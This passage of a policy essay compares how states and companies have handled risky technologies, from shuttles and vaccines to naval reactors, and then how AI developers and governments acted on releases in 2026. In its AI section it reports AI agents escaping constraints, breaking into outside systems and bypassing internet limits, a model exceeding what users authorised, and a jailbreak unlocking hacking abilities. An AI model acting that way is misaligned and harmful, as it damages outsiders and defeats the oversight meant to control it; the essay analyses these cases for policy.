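Neither organisation fully learned from its earlier accidents. After Challenger, NASA created an independent safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. In NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that decisions by politicians, engineers and managers had combined in the same way both times. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

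### Covid-19 vaccines

A new vaccine is a closer match for an advanced AI system than an aircraft or a reactor is. In 2020 vaccine developers had to decide when they had tested enough. They would have learned more about the risks from further tests, but they had rivals close behind them and knew that more people would die if they delayed.

On 11 August 2020 Russia approved the vaccine Sputnik V before its Phase 3 trial had begun. Developers first give a new vaccine to a few dozen or a few hundred people, then in Phase 3 give it to thousands and compare them with others who receive a placebo. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory, had developed Sputnik V with money from the state's investment fund and tested it on 76 people. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval himself. The vaccine was named after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space.

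If a side effect never appears in a trial of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 76 people, that limit is about 1 in 25. The Phase 3 trial of the vaccine made by the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine. For a side effect that never appeared among those 22,000 people, the limit is about 1 in 7,000.

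A group representing companies that run clinical trials in Russia asked the health ministry to delay approval. But the ministry both oversaw the institute and approved the vaccine. The first approval postponed general use until January 2021 but let some high-risk groups, such as doctors, get the vaccine earlier. Russia approved its vaccine almost four months before Britain approved Pfizer's, but Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December 2020, only three days before Britain started using the Pfizer vaccine.

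The Phase 3 results, published in February 2021, put Sputnik V's efficacy at 91.6%, though some outside scientists questioned the data. The vaccine probably worked well, but Russia could not have known that from data on 76 people, so the good outcome does not show that the decision was careful.

The American government also pressed for speed. CenterWatch's *Drugmakers Pledge Science over Speed in Vaccine Trials* reports that in early September 2020 President Trump promised vaccine approval as early as October. The presidential election was on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine companies issued a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 study, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The text, which Pfizer published, does not commit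 the companies to wait until a trial's scheduled end, so a company could still apply early if the interim results were good enough.

The pledge required little extra of the companies, because the FDA already expected such trials. It would have mattered if the White House had forced the FDA to weaken its standards, because the companies would have had to break a public promise to take advantage of the lower standards. The pledge also reduced the danger that one company would rush because it expected another to.

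On 6 October the FDA published a requirement that half of the participants in a vaccine trial be followed for at least two months after their last dose. This made an authorisation before the election practically impossible. The White House had tried to block the rule, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Pfizer had planned its first look at the results after 32 cases of Covid-19. It dropped that plan after talks with the FDA, and on 9 November it announced results based on 94 cases. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December. The companies could not legally sell a vaccine in the United States without the FDA's consent, so the regulator is probably the main reason they waited.

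Private companies elsewhere, under more permissive regulators, did not always wait.

| Vaccine | Developer | First use outside trials | Phase 3 results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm | Chinese state company | July 2020 | None |
| Sinovac | Private Chinese company | July 2020 | None |
| Sputnik V | Russian state laboratory | Autumn 2020 | None at first |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Private American and German companies | December 2020 | Yes, about 44,000 participants |
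| Moderna | Private American company with government funding | December 2020 | Yes, about 30,000 participants |
| Covaxin | Private Indian company with a state research council | January 2021 | None |

China's emergency programme treated the state company and the private one, Sinovac, alike, and Sinovac offered its vaccine to its own employees and their families. India approved Covaxin before anyone knew whether it prevented disease. The national regulator is therefore a better predictor of early release than ownership is. However, the comparison is incomplete because none of the state developers faced a regulator as independent as the FDA. Gamaleya might have waited under such a regulator. But a government that owns a vaccine may be less willing to tolerate an independent regulator, so ownership may still matter indirectly.

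Reputation also played a part. PharmTech's *Vaccine Developers Pledge to Stand with Science* reports that the speed of the work and its apparent politicisation had damaged public confidence and prompted the pledge. KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* (2020) says the pledge was meant to reassure people that the companies would not seek premature approval under government pressure. Dyer (2020) notes that a week earlier, seven drug industry executives had objected in an open letter to political considerations. Fear of lawsuits can explain little of this, because a 2005 American law protected the companies from nearly all claims over Covid-19 vaccines.

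These companies sell many other medicines, and a harmful vaccine could have driven away customers for all of them. Governments can lose trust too, and in a Levada Centre poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians did not want Sputnik V. But Putin did not depend on their trust in the way a drug company depends on the trust of doctors and patients.

Vaccines are an easier case than advanced AI for two reasons. The people who take a vaccine bear most of the risk, so buyers have a strong reason to care about safety, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt people who never used the system. Coming second was also profitable for Moderna, which announced its results a week after Pfizer and sold almost $18 billion of vaccine in 2021. In Tan's model of two states racing to deploy AGI, by contrast, the loser gets almost nothing, so each state rushes.

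### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus that had caused the pandemic of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The head of the federal disease control agency had advised that it was better to waste money on an unnecessary programme than to let people die for lack of one. Ford also faced an election that November, and having no vaccine in a pandemic would have hurt him far more than ordering one that wasn't needed.

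Private companies made the vaccine but would not supply it without insurance against lawsuits, which their insurers refused to provide. In August, Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place. While the companies faced the liability, they were less willing to release the vaccine than the government that later assumed that liability. The argument for state ownership predicts the opposite, although the insurers feared unfounded lawsuits as well as real harm.

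Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, within about a month of the first reports. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total. The pandemic never came, and the government paid close to $100 million to settle claims.

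Researchers had tested the vaccine on more than 5,000 people that spring. At a rate of one case per 100,000 people, a trial of 5,000 had only a 5% chance of including a case, and the trials of 2020 would probably have missed the risk too. Better testing could not realistically have prevented this harm, but officials could have stockpiled the vaccine until the virus spread beyond Fort Dix, as some scientists recommended. Officials limited the damage because doctors across the country could report what they saw and the government could stop the vaccinations at once. Developers can withdraw an AI system they run on their own computers, but not one that others have copied or that resists being shut down.

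### The American naval reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence that a state can handle a dangerous technology carefully. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from 1949 to 1982. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In 1991 GAO, which had often criticised the Department of Energy, told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies at the programme's laboratories and sites.

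The accident counts alone are less conclusive than they look. Civil nuclear power has had three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. That rate implies an average of about one accident in the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years, and about a one in three chance of none. How the Navy's programme worked is better evidence.

Rickover was cautious about first use. The Navy ran a full-sized prototype of its first submarine reactor in the Idaho desert in 1953, about a year and a half before the submarine Nautilus sailed. One run was long enough to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic. Rickover favoured proven designs and went along on the first sea trials of most nuclear submarines.

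He also thought nobody was really responsible for a decision unless one could name the person to blame if it went wrong. He interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, and their captains reported to him directly. His own representatives worked in the shipyards and at the contractors' plants, so bad news could reach him without passing through the managers it concerned. Outside examiners regularly tested each ship's crew, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor.

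Engineers who disagreed with a technical decision had their dissent recorded. If nobody dissented, managers had to examine the decision more critically. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster cited this practice as an example for NASA. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who gave the final approval.

The programme designed its reactors and also supervised their safety, an arrangement that failed at the American nuclear weapons plants. Long terms of office may help explain why the programme did better. Since Rickover retired, the set term for directors has been eight years, though not all have served it in full. If a system is equally likely to fail at any time over 20 years, a director who serves eight years from the start would be in office for two-fifths of the expected harm, compared with one-fifth for a minister who serves four.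 Rickover, who served 33 years, would have been in office for all of it. The programme also needed public trust, because an accident could have led cities and allies to close their ports to nuclear ships.

Rickover's care with reactors did not extend to the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The shipyard had tested 145 joints before the dive and found 14% below standard, but it left most of the others untested. The crew also could not restart the reactor quickly enough to drive the ship to the surface. The restart procedure was meant to protect the reactor but may have made the ship harder to save, and the programme later shortened it.

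The Navy responded with a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers the parts that keep seawater out and those that bring a flooding submarine to the surface. A shipyard must supply records, such as test results, showing that each part meets the standard, and a submarine without a certificate may not dive to its full depth. Separate officials control the schedule, the technical standards and the safety checks, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not received full certification.

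The Soviet navy's record was much worse. In 1961 a reactor cooling pipe leaked on the submarine K-19, which had no back-up cooling system. Crew members entered the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 workers refuelling another submarine near Vladivostok accidentally pulled out the control rods while lifting the reactor's lid, causing an explosion that killed ten. The navy had several other reactor accidents.

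The American and Soviet submarine fleets were both state-run and secret, and they were racing each other. One important difference was that the Soviet Union was behind. The United States already had submarines that could launch nuclear missiles from underwater, and Soviet leaders hurried K-19 into service to catch up. In models of an AI race, the side that is behind may likewise take more risks. Soviet industry also had worse quality control, so rivalry was not solely to blame.

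### What the pairs can show

In these cases, operators with the same kind of owner often differ as much as a state and a company do. The American naval reactors and nuclear weapons plants both belonged to the state, worked in secret during the Cold War and came under the same department, yet the reactors were run very carefully while the weapons plants polluted their surroundings for decades. Onagawa and Fukushima fared differently, though both were private plants under one regulator. Among private vaccine makers, Pfizer waited for Phase 3 results before selling its vaccine and Sinovac did not. Public and private failures can also be similar, as Chernobyl and Fukushima were, and Challenger and the 737 MAX. In all four cases, someone inside the organisation had identified the danger, managers were under pressure over cost or schedule, and the people meant to check the managers were too weak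 or too close to them.

Comparing these cases is a matter of judgement, because no common scale exists for weighing a badly designed reactor against an early vaccine approval. The cases are enough to reject both the claim that a state will be careful simply because it bears the harm and the claim that state operators must be careless. They are not enough to determine whether a typical government would release AI sooner or later than a typical company.

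Few of the cases are purely public or purely private. A private contractor advised NASA to launch Challenger, a government agency certified the 737 MAX, and private companies build the Navy's reactors. A state AI project that relied on today's companies would also be mixed.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Governments usually open inquiries only after an accident, so ignored warnings seldom come to light at organisations that have not had one. Suppose 80% of large organisations have ignored a serious warning. Even if ignored warnings had nothing to do with causing the four accidents, there would be a 41% chance of finding them in all four cases.

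The Soviet Union and Russia also account for several of the worst state examples here, so dictatorship may explain some of what looks like the effect of state ownership. Choosing different cases could make either companies or states look worse. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. In 1975 the state-run Banqiao dam and others nearby failed in China, killing tens of thousands.

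## How AI companies and governments have acted on release

As far as the public knew in early December 2026, no government or alliance had built a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Nobody can therefore yet make the most direct test of the argument, which would compare how long a state and a company each waited before releasing similar AI systems. In June, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* found that neither the United States nor China was close to taking over its leading laboratories, and there was no sign of a change in the autumn. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created in October will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). When the Justice Department set up its own AI unit in November, the attorney general said that American innovators would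 continue to drive development, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports.

A secret state project could exist without leaving any of these traces. The public can see governments only as customers, regulators and sponsors. A regulator's decisions about someone else's product are a poor guide to how the same officials would treat their own system. The minister in the running example felt 125 of the harm and got credit for a benefit of 40, which gave a threshold of 40 ÷ 125, or 32%. If the minister would get credit for a benefit of only 10 when a company launched the system, the threshold for allowing that launch would be 10 ÷ 125, or 8%. At a risk of 20%, this minister would stop the company's launch and approve the state's.

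### Companies under pressure to move

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) report that the new version dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

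This is good evidence that competition makes companies less cautious, which is one of Belfield's two reasons for ranking them last on safety. It is weak evidence about his other reason, that companies can leave other people to bear the harm, because the change did not affect how much Anthropic itself would lose in a catastrophe. A state project could adopt the same rule, with China in place of OpenAI.

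That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computer systems. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a less alarming case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website while the company was testing them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

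Outsiders suffered much of the damage, as we would expect from the first premise. But that premise is mainly about harm too large for a company to pay for, and these companies could easily have paid for the damage reported so far. Their carelessness needs another explanation, such as haste or a poor understanding of what the agents could do. A state laboratory might have both problems too. Several of the incidents happened during tests, so a developer can harm outsiders before it releases anything to customers.

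### Companies that held back

The same two companies also slowed down several times. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, halted outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

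In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Anthropic announced the fourth pause, a delay in training, in November.

Three of these four pauses followed an incident. One would not expect this from Trout's account of customers, since few buyers pay extra to protect strangers, and the victims were strangers. The companies may have feared regulators, bad publicity or their own staff's reaction, or they may have learned that their systems were more dangerous than they had thought. Either way, the first premise looks weaker for accidents that a company survives and the public hears about. The pauses are much less reassuring about a catastrophe, because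 a developer that slows down only after an accident would act too late if the first accident were catastrophic.

A pause in training does not always delay a release, but OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company in the running example would release any system with less than a 50% risk of catastrophe, and nothing suggests that OpenAI thought the risk was that high. Ordinary commercial motives could still explain the decision, because a company has strong reasons to prevent an agent from exceeding its instructions and damaging customers' own files and accounts.

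Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is harder to explain this way. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It did so without waiting for an attack, and most of the people hackers might have attacked with the model were not Anthropic's customers. This makes it the best case in 2026 of a private developer holding back a release to protect outsiders. It is uncertain how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because a limited release can still earn money from large customers.

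In September 2026, some company heads asked for a slower pace across the industry. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

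These appeals suggest that some company heads would wait longer if their rivals did too. They are weaker evidence of caution than a cancelled launch, because a company gives nothing up by making an appeal, and one near the lead might want everyone to stop where they are. But if the appeals are sincere, competition is making companies less cautious than they would otherwise be, and a government could change that by making them all wait, without owning any of them.

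### The Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a limited group of users Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

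Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the administration's reasons. Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a jailbreak that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials said Anthropic did not take their request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

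Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying the demonstration it saw had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The warning that led to the order came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's point that separate companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, a check that a single state project would lose.

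The restriction ended on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls. OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch.

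The episode supports the third premise, that officials act on the harm. They took one of the country's leading products off the market because of a harm that might happen, although the danger was much less visible than a closing steel plant. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In this case, the government was more cautious about a release than the company.

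But the order would have let Americans keep using both models if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones. A model that might escape human control would be just as dangerous in American hands. The officials were mainly worried about hostile foreigners misusing Fable. In the earlier models of rivalry between states, that rivalry was a reason to hurry, but here it became a reason to restrict access. It need not make a government restrict its own use, which is also a form of release. Reports in early June described the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In late June the government also released Mythos again to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable, the version with more safeguards, was still unavailable to the public.

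The threat of another such order could make companies more careful without a change of ownership. Suppose the company in the running example expects an even chance that officials will take a hastily released model offline, in which case it would lose 4. Its expected gain from releasing early falls from 5 to 3, and its threshold falls from 50% to 30%. Anthropic had an extra reason to worry because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that investors would dislike a government being able to switch off the company's products whenever it chose.

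The main weakness of this kind of control is that nobody knew the rules in advance. According to the Cairo Review, the technology companies, the intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them. A developer can't adjust its testing to a standard that officials set after the launch.

### Early access to new models

On 2 June, ten days before the government restricted Fable, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones to cover. The order stated that it did not authorise a compulsory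 licence or any other requirement to get approval before a release.

The scheme therefore might not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking, and a developer who disliked the government's findings could release its model anyway. In practice, the scheme may be less voluntary than its text suggests. The Cairo Review cites reports that AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before major launches.

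An earlier draft, from May, allowed more time, up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said that day that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

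The shorter testing period could make a large difference. If testers working at a steady rate had a 50% chance of finding a hidden fault in 90 days, they would have only about a 21% chance of finding it in 30. The order supports the third premise a little, because officials wanted to see dangerous models before release. The change from the May draft weakens that premise, since officials accepted less testing time after the industry objected. It also weakens the fourth, because the president gave the American lead as a reason for not signing the draft.

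### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories promised to monitor what their models could do, hire outside auditors and set up independent committees to supervise the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials on 3 December to agree on deadlines. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

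Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Nothing in the dates agreed in December requires a company to delay a launch if the auditor finds a fault. An auditor could still make bad news harder for managers to ignore, as the US Navy's recorded dissents did. But by relying on promises, the government gave up its power to make all the competitors wait at once.

The Super Intelligence Force has so far concentrated on what happens after an accident. Officials are considering whether to make AI companies report incidents. Speaking about AI systems that hack websites, Clayton, who chairs the force, has told companies, "If your product does that, you are responsible." If the government enforced this, companies would bear more of the harm they cause, even if their ownership stayed the same.

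The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so for now it has little power to enforce anything itself. However, one of its leaders also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which does enforce laws. On 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules.

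Emil Michael, a vice chair of the force, will run the system for reporting incidents. He is also the defence undersecretary who wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and he has said that his department never used AI to its full potential. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over its weapons plants. Michael's is less extreme, since he would receive warnings about companies' systems rather than judge the safety of a weapon he had built. But many of those warnings would concern models his department uses or wants to use.

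### How the armed forces adopt AI

A government makes its own release decision whenever it gives a model to its soldiers or officials, even if a company built the model. The American armed forces therefore provide the closest available evidence of how a state treats its own systems. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for what the administration now calls the Department of War, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three memoranda that together set an agenda of "wartime speed" for military AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

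Hegseth's military AI strategy requires the department to give the forces the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, quotes Hegseth as saying that "the time is now to accelerate AI integration". It also says the strategy's standard for new projects includes aggressive timelines and "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning".

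Learning from failure is sensible when failures are small and reversible, but not when they could be catastrophic. The 30-day limit also leaves little time for separate military tests. If a developer gave officials access to a new model for 30 days and then released it to everyone, the military could be using it within 60 days of the government first getting access. The extra testing in the laboratory example at the start took six months.

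This evidence weakens the fourth premise, because the government wanted to stay ahead of other countries and so set a deadline for using AI rather than a minimum time for testing it. The deadline applies only to models that companies have already tested and released, and many soldiers will use them for office work, so the added danger may often be small. The danger grows when a model gets access to secret data or weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano discuss the department's plan to run commercial models, such as Grok from Musk's company xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks.

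### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department demanded fewer limits on Anthropic's Claude models, which it was already using. Anthropic had made the models available on classified systems but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk".

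The company was more cautious than the government in this dispute. That weakens the claim that a state would be more careful with AI, at least for autonomous weapons, which could kill people by mistake if a model misinterpreted its orders. Surveillance raises a different problem, because the harm would come from officials using the system as they intended. Officials can reasonably object that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how to defend the country, but giving the government that decision would not make an unreliable weapon safer.

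A government that punishes a supplier for setting limits also makes those limits more expensive to keep. Suppose the company in the running example would lose government business worth 3 unless it released a system without further tests. Its gain from an early release would rise from 5 to 8, and its threshold from 50% to 80%. Belfield's allied project and other partnerships would make companies depend heavily on government contracts, which would let officials push them towards either more caution or less.

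Within a few months, the same government penalised Anthropic for limits it considered too strict and for safeguards it considered too weak. Both decisions make sense if officials mainly wanted control over who could use the models and for what. A state that owned a laboratory would have that control from the start, and the government's conduct in 2026 suggests that such a state might restrict public access while giving its own agencies early access.

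### President Trump against braking

Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that it could give Chinese companies an advantage. In a reversal of the usual roles, leading executives were urging caution in September 2026 while Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. As of 4 December he still maintained that nobody could put the brakes on AI development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

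Clayton has given a more careful version of this argument. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the risks from its adversaries. His reasoning resembles Tan's saviour premium, which grows with the harm and with a state's belief that it is more careful than its rival. A government that reasoned this way could hurry because it was very worried about a catastrophe. Officials might also use the argument to justify a race they wanted for other reasons, and their public statements do not show which motive matters more.

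These statements are strong evidence against the fourth premise for this administration, but much weaker evidence about states in general. A different president might listen to the company heads who asked for a slower pace. The comparison is also between what a government said and what companies did, and in June the same administration took down a model that its developer wanted to keep online.

The US government has made some effort to reduce its rivalry with China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence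 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either side check whether the other was holding back a dangerous system. Katzke and Futerman think both sides would need to be able to check this before they could safely wait.

### How China steers its companies

China's government has more power over AI companies than the American government does, but it has not taken over the leading ones. The Cairo Review calls this approach state steering. Companies must register their models and undergo security reviews, and officials influence them through government purchases, access to computing power, partnerships with state-owned firms and informal guidance from the Communist Party. A 2025 law confirmed that private companies remain an important part of the economy.

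China's government has reasons not to take over the country's AI companies. They depend on skilled engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a takeover might drive away the people who make the models good. A state-owned laboratory could fall behind even with better access to computing power. This suggests that states may avoid owning AI developers because they want fast progress.

State steering can encourage release as well as delay it. Registration gives Chinese officials a chance to stop a model before the public uses it, which American officials lack under their voluntary scheme. But China's AI Plus policy encourages companies and public bodies to use AI throughout industry, services and government, so the officials who can delay a release are also rewarded for meeting a target for wide use. Their decisions probably depend on how their superiors judge them, as in Chinese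 coal mining.

The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harsher control if a company resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious safety or political incident, war threatened over Taiwan, or the United States reached a dangerous level of AI capability first. Only a safety incident clearly relates to the concern in the third premise. The other triggers are about keeping control or keeping up with the United States, so a government takeover would not necessarily mean that Chinese officials had become more worried about accidents.

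Each government's steps towards control can also alarm the other. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. Some American analysts think China's private laboratories are effectively part of the state. If officials on both sides share these views, they may treat every commercial launch as a move in a military race, even before either government owns a laboratory.

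The Fable restriction may have had another unwanted effect. The Cairo Review argues that it gave foreign users a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Washington cannot cut off access to them. Anthropic took Fable offline on the day it received the order, but the developer of a dangerous open-weight model could not withdraw it after thousands of people had copied it.
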